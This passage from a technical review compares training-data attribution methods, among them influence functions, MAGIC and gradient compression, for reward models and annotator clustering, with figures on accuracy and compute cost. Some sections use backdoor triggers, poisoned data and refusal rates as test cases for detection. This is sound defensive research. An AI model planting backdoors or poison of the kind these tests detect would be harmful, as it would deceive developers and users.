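After grouping annotators, a developer may delete a group's labels, or the labels with the most harmful influence scores, and expect the reward model to change in a particular way. Researchers test such predictions by retraining a model on the altered data and comparing the result with the change predicted from the scores.

### Three retraining tests

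Leave-one-out retraining removes one example, trains the model again and measures the change in a chosen quantity, such as validation loss. This tests an influence score directly, but one example among thousands usually has a tiny effect. Two training runs on identical data can also end differently because of random starting weights and data order, and this variation can easily hide that effect.

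The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses larger removals. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, retrains the model without each subset, and records how much the chosen quantity changes. The attribution method predicts each change by adding up the scores of the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

Suppose a method predicts that removing comparisons A, B, C and D would change the validation loss by +0.04, +0.01, −0.02 and −0.03. The researcher retrains the model three times, leaving out two comparisons each time:

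| Removed | Predicted change | Predicted rank | Actual change | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.05 | 1 | +0.02 | 2 |
| A and D | +0.01 | 2 | +0.03 | 1 |
| C and D | −0.05 | 3 | −0.01 | 3 |

With three subsets, the rank correlation is 1 minus a quarter of the sum of the squared differences in rank. The differences here are 1, 1 and 0, so the LDS is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The LDS depends only on the order of the changes, so it would have been 1 if every actual change had been a tenth of the predicted one. A real test needs many more subsets, because random guesses would put three in the right order one time in six.

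*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) showed that if the effects of individual examples are additive, the LDS is roughly the correlation between the estimated and true influence scores across the training data. An LDS of 0.25 would then mean the estimates account for about 6% of the variation in the true scores.

The remaining test deletes the examples that a method ranks highest, retrains the model, and compares the result with that of deleting the same number at random. This is closest to what a developer would do in practice, but it doesn't evaluate the rest of the ranking.

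### The 2024 negative study

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic computed influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, which makes the Hessian manageable by treating each layer separately and building each layer's part from much smaller matrices. Checking the scores by retraining a model of that size hundreds of times would have been impractical.

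Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the approach on smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA. They compared two approximations of the influence function (DataInf and LiSSA) and plain gradient similarity against RepSim, which matches examples by the model's internal activity. For each test output, they checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the expected category, such as the same type of grammar exercise or the same backdoor trigger.

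| Task | Three gradient methods, Llama-2 | Three gradient methods, Mistral | RepSim, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 93–95% | 83–93% | 98–100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0–7% | 10–21% | 96–98% |
| Emotions, five categories | 27–33% | 36–44% | 89–92% |
| Grammar, ten categories | 14–39% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, ten categories | 98–99% | 94–96% | 100% |
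| Backdoor with one trigger | 72–73% | 79–82% | 100% |
| Backdoors with five triggers | 26–43% | 16–20% | 96–100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, the gradient methods did no better on Llama-2 than picking examples at random.

Most of these tests didn't retrain a model. Instead, the researchers assumed that the most influential example would come from the same category as the output. But a model might learn part of an answer from other categories, and a method that correctly identified those examples would get no credit. In the one retraining test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. The models trained on RepSim's selections did better on emotions and grammar, while all the models did about equally well on arithmetic.

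Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Their evidence for the weak link is that fine-tuning on harmful or benign examples moved Llama-2's parameters equally far, although one model then complied with 91% of harmful requests and the other with 0.5%. The equal distances are a weak objection to influence scores, which also depend on the direction of the shift.

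### Methods that nearly match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that influence scores can be accurate for neural networks. Unlike the classical formula, MAGIC doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, because it differentiates through the training run itself:

1. Train the model with a fixed random seed and data order, saving enough information to reconstruct every step.
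2. Compute the gradient of the target, such as validation loss, at the final parameters.
3. Go back through training one step at a time. At each step, calculate how the weight of every example in the batch affected the target through that update, then pass the gradient back to the previous step.
4. Add up each example's contributions.

MAGIC computes the exact rate at which the target changes with each example's weight. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data, MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, MAGIC achieved 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

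The prediction applies only to one run, with its seed and data order. It is less accurate for larger removals, such as 20% of the data, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of examples from those early steps.

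Each target needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. However, the average loss on a validation set counts as one target, so a developer screening labels against one trusted set would need only one pass. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC this way for imitation learning, where a model learns to copy demonstrations. It scores every demonstration against a single measure of performance.

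Chen and colleagues reduced the computation needed to score many targets. A single backward pass can measure any weighted combination of targets, so they chose a few informative combinations and estimated the individual scores from those. They tested the method on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

They also found that the best combinations depend on the goal. Every target should count equally when maximising the LDS, but targets with larger effects should count more when reproducing the full table of scores as closely as possible. A developer who wanted to cluster comparisons by their scores on several validation sets would care more about reproducing the table, because errors in it distort the distances between comparisons.

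MAGIC has not been tested on reward models in either paper, but the procedure applies to any model with smooth training.

### Causes of error in cheaper methods

MAGIC's results suggest that non-convex training doesn't prevent accurate attribution. The errors come from the shortcuts that cheaper methods take.

*Approximating the training run.* Trajectory-based methods estimate how one example's effect spreads through the later steps of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with retraining runs that left one example out of a single step. Existing methods assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Accounting for this improved the rank correlation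 in every test:

| Model and data | Learning rate | Method assuming SGD | Method accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

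Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left, although Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the remaining steps only on small image classifiers. If a developer trained on annotators' batches in the order they arrived, the scores would therefore be less reliable for early batches than for late ones.

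*Poor curvature estimates.* The Hessian of a large network is often impossible to invert because the loss is flat in many directions. A common fix adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The inverse is then 1/λ in every flat direction, so the correction treats those directions alike. Li and colleagues argue that this makes influence functions little better than gradient similarity, and the two performed similarly in their tests. But they illustrated the argument only with simulated matrices of up to 2,048 rows. The argument also doesn't cover the few sharply curved directions, where the correction still matters. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling slightly altered versions of the model, much as *Patterning in Practice* did for a reward model.

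In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide controlled evidence that redundant examples and distractors make attribution less accurate. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When only one document stated each fact, TRAK, which compares randomly projected gradients, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and the figure for EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that resembled the test question but had nothing to do with the answer reduced TRAK's figure almost to zero.

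Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model's confidence. The usual gradient for a token contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Like a comparison's residual, this factor is close to zero for anything the model has learned well. Replacing the loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), removes the factor. On a separate benchmark, they ranked documents, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. When they deleted the most documents, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK.

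Applying the same correction to a comparison means dividing the gradient by the residual, because the log-odds of the recorded choice equal the score gap Δ. Like scaling gradients to length one, this would make memorised poison easier to find but discard the information in the residual.

Ilyas and Engstrom divide prediction error into a part that a better method could remove and a part caused by randomness in training. They fix the seed in their experiments to eliminate the random part, so their results don't show how large it is in ordinary training of a large model.

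*Model and dataset size.* Li and colleagues suggest that scale makes attribution harder, but they tested only two models of similar size. MAGIC was nearly exact on a two-billion-parameter model, and Yu and colleagues found that adding more facts had less effect than repeating each one. The claim that size alone makes attribution harder is therefore still an inference.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

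Even when a score is accurate, deleting a few examples may not change the model much. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the training examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. They worked with four models of one to seven billion parameters and altered 2.5% of the training examples by either deleting them, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers. They then retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

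Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a clear pattern either. Rewriting the answers had larger and more lasting effects, and generally worked better on examples chosen by influence than on random ones.

The researchers repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests, using the largest model, which scored 0.84 for safety on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Deleting the examples EK-FAC ranked as most helpful lowered the score to 0.83, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.81. Rewriting the answers in the top-ranked examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. EK-FAC had therefore found examples that mattered, although deleting them had little effect.

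In a linear reward model, switching a preference label changes the gradient by z, the difference between the two responses' features. Deleting the comparison changes it only by z times the residual, which is one minus the probability the model gives the recorded label. If the residual is 0.05, switching the label has 20 times the immediate effect of deleting the comparison. Correcting labels, as Min and colleagues did, may therefore change a reward model more than pruning them. For the same reason, mistakenly switching a sincere minority's labels is riskier than deleting them.

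Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, that removing selected examples often did worse than removing random ones when the target was a broad behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Their methods included classifiers trained on the model's activations and a language model that read every document, so the difficulty isn't specific to gradients. A broad behaviour may come from small contributions across most of the data, or may already exist before fine-tuning. If most annotators prefer long answers, that preference could be equally hard to filter out.

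Deletion has worked better on narrower problems. *Concept Influence* tested it on a seven-billion-parameter model with four fine-tuning datasets, including ones of bad medical advice and insecure code, that cause broader misbehaviour. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the misbehaviour, and approximations that need less compute did about as well as influence functions in many of the tests. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) removed up to 0.6% of the training data for a small model of literary texts. This raised the loss on the outputs they were tracing more than removing data ranked by rival methods did, but they checked only four outputs.

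### Removing an annotator's labels

The usual way to estimate the effect of removing an annotator's labels as a group is to add up the labels' individual influence scores. The painkiller example shows when this estimate is wrong.

The pooled model gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.70, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. A group's estimated influence is its share of the labels times its average gradient, divided by the curvature. The curvature is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the minority's average gradient is 0.60.

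| Removed | Estimated rise in score gap | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| One minority member with 1% of all labels | 0.01 × 0.60 / 0.21 = 0.0286 | 0.0290 |
| The whole minority, with 25% of all labels | 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.21 = 0.71 | 1.35 |

The estimate is almost exact for removing one person but predicts only about half the effect of removing the whole group. This is because it assumes that the curvature stays the same, but removing a quarter of the data removes a quarter of the curvature, and the loss flattens further as the model's predictions become more confident.

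In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) similarly found that predicted group effects in real datasets often had large errors but still correlated well with the actual effects. Their theoretical analysis showed that this correlation depends on properties of the data and isn't guaranteed. A developer could reasonably use summed scores to decide which annotators to investigate first, but should retrain the model before relying on the predicted size of the change.

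A high LDS doesn't show that attribution scores can predict the effect of removing a subgroup, because LDS is measured by removing random subsets. The effects of randomly chosen labels largely cancel out, while one group's labels tend to push the model in the same direction. With 1,000 labels in the painkiller example, removing a random quarter would typically change the score gap by about 0.04. Removing the minority changes it by 1.35, which is far outside the range covered by random removals.

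No published study appears to have compared predicted and actual effects of removing individual annotators from a language model's reward data.

### What clustering needs instead

Clustering requires that people with similar preferences have similar gradients, and that the same groups appear when the developer trains the model again. It doesn't involve predicting the effects of retraining. Multiplying every gradient by ten would leave the clusters unchanged, although a method that overestimated every effect tenfold would be useless for prediction.

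Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, measured how much these two requirements diverge. They fine-tuned seven language models of up to eight billion parameters on five datasets and compared 12 attribution methods on 1,000 examples from each dataset. For each method, they calculated the similarity between all pairs of examples, then checked how closely the resulting tables matched across methods. They also compared the methods' rankings of training examples.

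Raw gradients, gradients scaled to length one, and gradients adjusted for the optimiser or by an approximate Hessian all produced similar tables of inner products between examples. But the rankings from plain gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method were almost uncorrelated on average. K-means depends only on these inner products, so methods with closely matching tables should find much the same clusters even when their rankings disagree.

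Another of their tests suggests why the rankings disagreed. It measured how well one method's scores predicted which of two examples another method ranked higher, allowing the order to be reversed for each target. Plain gradients predicted the Hessian-based order well, even though the average correlation between the two was near zero. This implies that the two methods agreed for some targets and ranked examples in nearly opposite orders for others. A developer who relied on a reversed ranking would delete the most useful labels, but the reversal wouldn't affect clusters of the gradients themselves.

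Tests of whether a method can find examples of the same category are more worrying for clustering, because they measure gradient similarity directly. In Li and colleagues' study, the training example with the most similar gradient under Llama-2 had the right emotion only 27% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Clustering those gradients would probably not recover the five emotions. Averaging over many comparisons from one annotator could help, but only if the similarity between individual gradients contains some information about preferences.

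| Documented problem | Likely effect on clusters of gradients |
|---|---|
| Wrong size or sign of predicted effects | None |
| Errors that build up over a long training run | None directly, since clustering doesn't estimate later effects |
| Wrong optimiser or poor Hessian | Probably small, judging by Schoenegger and Roth's results |
| Short gradients for well-learned examples | Harmful, unless the developer rescales them or uses held-out data |
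| Distractors with similar wording | Harmful, because examples can cluster by wording |
| Many examples that teach the same thing | Mixed: their gradients may form a denser cluster but also become shorter |
| Random seeds and choice of checkpoint | Unknown |

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the examples that each method ranked as most similar. In maths and code data, examples with similar gradients tended to share a structure, such as breaking a problem into steps. In other data, refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements about when the model's knowledge ends. Gradients can evidently link examples on unrelated topics when the answers behave alike, which clustering by values would require, but these links may also reflect only the format of the answers.

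No published study appears to have measured whether gradient clusters of training examples stay the same across seeds and checkpoints. Schoenegger and Roth report clusters that are stable across models and datasets, but they are clusters of attribution methods, not of training examples. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of gradient methods fluctuated between checkpoints during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high. This suggests that gradient similarities can change considerably.

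A developer could test whether the clusters are stable by training the reward model with several seeds, clustering the annotators each time and calculating the adjusted Rand index between the results. The gradients can't be compared entry by entry because LoRA's random starting matrices give each run different coordinates. Suppose there are two equal groups and each run puts a random 10% of annotators in the wrong one. Each clustering would score about 0.64 against the true groups, but two runs would score about 0.41 against each other.

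The runs would share some errors because they use the same labels. Clusters based on prompt topics would also be stable across runs. Agreement between runs can therefore rule out training randomness as the cause of the clusters, but it can't show that they reflect values. Yu and colleagues trained and released three models with different seeds for each of their datasets, so researchers could start by checking whether documents about the same invented fact cluster together in all three.

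## Compute and storage cost

To analyse preference data by gradient, the developer has to run the reward model forwards and backwards on every comparison, store the gradients, estimate the curvature of the loss (for influence scores), and cluster or score the results.

### The published case

Min and colleagues measured most of these costs for their eight-billion-parameter reward model. Each LoRA gradient has 41,947,136 numbers. At four bytes per number, one gradient takes 168 MB and 100,000 take 16.8 TB (the paper gives 15.6 TB because it uses binary units). Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers reduced the total to 26 GB.

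DataInf, an influence method that doesn't compress gradients, computes each gradient at least twice because storing the full gradients is impractical. This took 28.8 hours for 100,000 comparisons. The compressed version computes each gradient only once, which took 11.1 hours, or 0.4 seconds per comparison, and scoring took another 92 seconds. Compression hardly affected detection, with an AUC for length bias of 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without.

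| | 100,000 comparisons | One million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, full LoRA gradients | 16.8 TB | 168 TB |
| Storage, compressed | 26 GB | 262 GB |
| Computing and compressing gradients | 11.1 hours | 111 hours |
| Scoring compressed gradients | 92 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Computing and scoring without compression | 28.8 hours | 288 hours |

The right-hand column shows the measured figures multiplied by ten. These estimates assume the same model, hardware and average answer length, and disks fast enough to supply 262 GB during scoring. The gradients can be computed independently, so eight GPUs could reduce the 111 hours to about 14.

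Storing gradients is most useful when the developer wants to try several validation sets, because scoring against each new set then takes minutes. If the developer has only one validation set and already has a curvature estimate, they can reduce each gradient to one score and discard it.

### The backward pass

Computing a separate gradient for each example takes little more arithmetic than ordinary training. For each weight matrix, training multiplies the layer's inputs by the gradients at its outputs and sums the products over the whole batch. To get per-example gradients, a developer sums the products separately for each example. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) does this for LoRA with the same number of operations as the usual calculation. A gradient pass over the data should therefore take about as much compute as one epoch of training, and recording gradients during training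 avoids most of that compute.

Liu and colleagues measured the overhead with dattri-LLM, the data attribution library they released in September 2026. They compared every example in a batch with a target example and dropped the worse half before updating a one-billion-parameter model. Including the scoring, each training step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89.

When annotators label the same pair of answers, their gradients differ only in sign and residual, so one backward pass is enough for all of them. MultiPref has four labels on each of 10,461 pairs. At the speed Min and colleagues reported, computing its gradients would take about 70 minutes this way, compared with 4.6 hours with a separate pass for every label.

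The computation is slower for larger models but still feasible. On four H200 GPUs, dattri-LLM processed 84 sequences of 512 tokens per second with a seven-billion-parameter model and 5.6 with a 110-billion-parameter model, including an EK-FAC curvature estimate. A comparison contains two sequences, one for each answer, so a million comparisons with sequences of that length would take about 6.6 hours with the smaller model and just over four days with the larger one. These tests used language-modelling loss, but a reward model of the same size requires nearly the same computation.

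### Random projection and its error

A dense random matrix that reduced 42 million numbers to 65,536 would itself take up 11 TB. *Select or Project?* (2026) estimates that a projection matrix for all the weights of a 1.2-billion-parameter model would need petabytes. Min and colleagues avoid the matrix with a method called OPORP:

1. Shuffle the entries of the gradient into a random order.
2. Multiply each entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random.
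3. Divide the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries and add up each bin.

Every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs. When the developer takes the inner product of two compressed gradients, corresponding original entries have been multiplied by the same sign, so their products add up to the true inner product. Products of different entries have random signs and mostly cancel out.

The remaining error comes from the projection. For two gradients at right angles, the estimated cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 1/√m, where m is the length of the compressed gradient. This is about 0.004 for m = 65,536 and 0.011 for m = 8,192, another common choice.

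The projection error is small enough for a developer to detect some of the signals they would look for. In the broad poisoning attack described earlier, any two poisoned gradients had a similarity of about 0.04, which is ten times the error. A weaker signal could disappear. For example, if a subgroup's shared values account for a component of 0.05 in each member's unit-length gradient and the rest is unrelated, two such gradients have a similarity of 0.05², or 0.0025, which is less than the projection error.

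Chance similarity between gradients is a bigger obstacle than compression. If the unrelated parts of the gradients vary in only about 500 directions, two comparisons will have a similarity of around 0.045 by chance, more than ten times the projection error. Storing the full gradients would not reduce this similarity.

### Averaging before clustering

Averaging each annotator's gradients helps with both problems. In the same example, the expected similarity between two members of the subgroup rises from 0.0025 for single comparisons to about 0.02 for averages of ten and 0.33 for averages of 200, because averaging shrinks the unrelated parts but not the shared component. The projection error stays at about 0.004 because it depends on the compressed length, not on the number of gradients averaged.

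The developer needs to store only one running sum per annotator, adding each gradient to the sum and then discarding the gradient. For MultiPref's 227 annotators, full LoRA averages would take 38 GB, which fits in a workstation's memory, while separate gradients would take 7 TB. For Community Alignment's 3,196 annotators, full averages would take 537 GB and compressed ones less than 1 GB. The compression is a linear projection, so applying it before or after averaging gives the same result.

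Clustering also takes less compute and memory with one average gradient per annotator. K-means on a million compressed gradients reads 262 GB in every round, and a method that compares all pairs would need about 2 TB just to store the similarities. Averages for 3,196 annotators form only about five million pairs. But discarding the separate gradients rules out some later checks, such as forming clusters from medical questions and testing them on legal ones. Keeping one sum per annotator and subject would still allow that check.

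Anonymous data can't be averaged by person. Sridharan and colleagues offer a partial solution that keeps only the cluster centres and a small buffer of recent gradients. It needs little storage, but it refines the centres over several passes through the data and has to recompute the gradients or read them from disk each time.

### Curvature and accuracy

Influence scores require a curvature estimate, but clustering plain gradients does not. Using a 410-million-parameter model on one GPU, Liu and colleagues scored 1,024 sequences with compressed gradients in 41 seconds by gradient similarity and 58 seconds with EK-FAC. Without compression, gradient similarity took 45 seconds and EK-FAC took 223 seconds.

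Compression also affects influence and clustering differently. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the usual guarantee for random projection covers distances between gradients, which K-means uses, but not influence, which multiplies by the inverse of the curvature. If a method inverts the compressed curvature without regularisation, the compressed gradients need at least as many dimensions as there are directions with nonzero curvature, which can approach the number of training examples.

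Adding a constant λ to the curvature, as is usual, relaxes this requirement. The necessary length then depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum of c/(c + λ) over the curvatures c. With curvatures of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the four terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, so the effective dimension is 2.4. In tests on small image classifiers, Hu and colleagues needed lengths of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension to approach the best attainable LDS. Min and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using DataInf, which needs only inner products between gradients.

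Liu and colleagues also tested how much extra computation improves accuracy. They trained three models on 512 short sequences, retrained each model 50 times with one sequence left out, and correlated the attribution scores with the actual changes in loss on 64 validation sequences. The table gives the average rank correlation and the time to score all 64 on one B200 GPU. AdamW-influence is the trajectory-based method that accounts for the AdamW optimiser, and its reduced version uses ten random samples of 8,192 gradient entries per layer.

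| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, reduced | 0.76 in 28 s | 0.64 in 103 s | 0.63 in 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.85 in 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 in 15 s | 0.42 in 50 s | 0.30 in 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66 in 17 s | 0.43 in 447 s | 0.40 in 3,444 s |
| MAGIC | 0.83 in 1,265 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |

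On the largest model, the reduced AdamW method was 20 times faster than full EK-FAC and more accurate. The choice of method mattered more than avoiding compression. But the training runs lasted only 16 updates, which probably favours trajectory-based methods, since their errors build up over longer runs. MAGIC's memory problem comes partly from training every parameter, which Ilyas and Engstrom avoided by using LoRA.

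### One bit per number

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) stores gradients even more compactly. The method rescales each gradient by the estimated curvature, keeps the directions in which the training gradients vary most, and records only the sign of each coordinate, plus one overall size per layer. For a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduces a gradient from 12.95 GB to 57.8 KB and takes 0.1 seconds per example on one B200 GPU.

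A hundred thousand of these one-bit gradients occupy only 5.8 GB, but the method also needs matrices that are shared by all examples and stay the same size however many there are. These matrices take 481 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model. By the same formula, they take about 240 GB for the seven-billion-parameter model, far more than the gradients. One-bit storage therefore saves the most on datasets much larger than a typical set of comparisons. Keeping 256 coordinates per layer instead of 2,048 would reduce the matrices to an eighth of their size.

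On GPT-2, one-bit gradients of 96 KB predicted retraining results better than other methods did with gradients of 1,536 KB. *LoRIF* (2026) also found that, for a given amount of storage, keeping more dimensions and describing each gradient less precisely works better. For larger models, Heo and colleagues checked only whether their rankings matched those of full EK-FAC. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because full EK-FAC reached a correlation of only 0.40 on the seven-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' tests.

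The method may also work less well for clustering than for influence scoring. It keeps the directions of greatest variation, which minimises the average error over all examples, but a subgroup that supplies 1% of the examples has little effect on that average. The compression could therefore remove the direction that distinguishes the subgroup, whereas a random projection treats all directions alike. A developer who wants annotator averages should compute them before reducing the numbers to signs.

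### Using fewer parameters

The full gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in half precision, about 100 times as much as Min and colleagues' LoRA gradient. The gradient of the final scoring layer alone is far smaller than either. It has as many numbers as the model's internal state, so if that state has 4,096 numbers, the gradients for 100,000 comparisons take 1.6 GB without compression. The developer can calculate them directly from the answers' internal states, without a backward pass. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes a similar advantage of methods that use internal states, since projection makes gradients smaller but each one still requires a full backward pass.

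The evidence on what these shortcuts lose is indirect. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) found that a language model's gradient is concentrated in its output layer, with only a few percent in each internal layer. That may not hold for a reward model, whose scoring layer has a single row of weights. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that middle attention layers gave better influence estimates than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. If the same is true of reward models, using only the scoring layer's gradient could miss useful information.

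Sridharan and colleagues compared their method, which clusters uncompressed LoRA gradients, with ELREA, which first compresses gradients to 8,192 numbers. With a seven-billion-parameter model, ELREA's accuracy on the mixed data was 56.2%, about three points below their method's. Sridharan and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in compression. However, ELREA also combines the answers of several specialised models, while their method chooses one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. No published experiment appears to have compared LoRA, scoring-layer and full gradients as ways to find groups of annotators.

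### Cheaper alternatives

Training a mixture of full reward models usually takes more compute than the gradient method. Retraining two models over five rounds takes ten training runs, while the gradient method takes one training run and one gradient pass. The mixture takes little compute if the developer freezes the language model, saves its internal state for each answer once, and trains only a small scoring layer for each group.

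Clustering embeddings takes even less compute. When Sridharan and colleagues assigned new prompts to existing clusters, computing an embedding took 5 milliseconds per prompt, while computing a gradient took 2,089. Embeddings of the text alone don't capture which response the annotator chose, but subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and averaging the differences for each annotator adds that information. A developer should try clustering these averages before running backward passes.

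Collecting repeat labels takes annotators' time rather than computing time. Three hundred repeat labels would add 0.03% to a dataset of a million comparisons. They could measure persistent disagreement on a few important questions, but they wouldn't show which annotators belong to the same subgroup across the rest of the data.

### The cost that limits use

Compressing or averaging the gradients keeps storage manageable, and clustering them takes little time once they exist. Most of the time goes to the backward passes, which took over 99% of it in Min and colleagues' compressed method. Anyone with enough compute to train the reward model can make one pass over the data, but a credible result needs many passes because the stored gradients belong to one checkpoint of one model.

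Checking the clusters with five random seeds and 20 datasets of simulated choices, as described earlier, takes 25 training runs, each followed by a gradient pass. If a training epoch takes as long as a gradient pass and each run lasts one epoch, 100,000 comparisons would take about 555 hours, or 23 days, on one GPU at the speed Min and colleagues reported. A million comparisons would take about 29 days on eight GPUs. A developer short of computing time could run these checks on the scoring layer alone, and run the backward passes only for a grouping that survives the checks.
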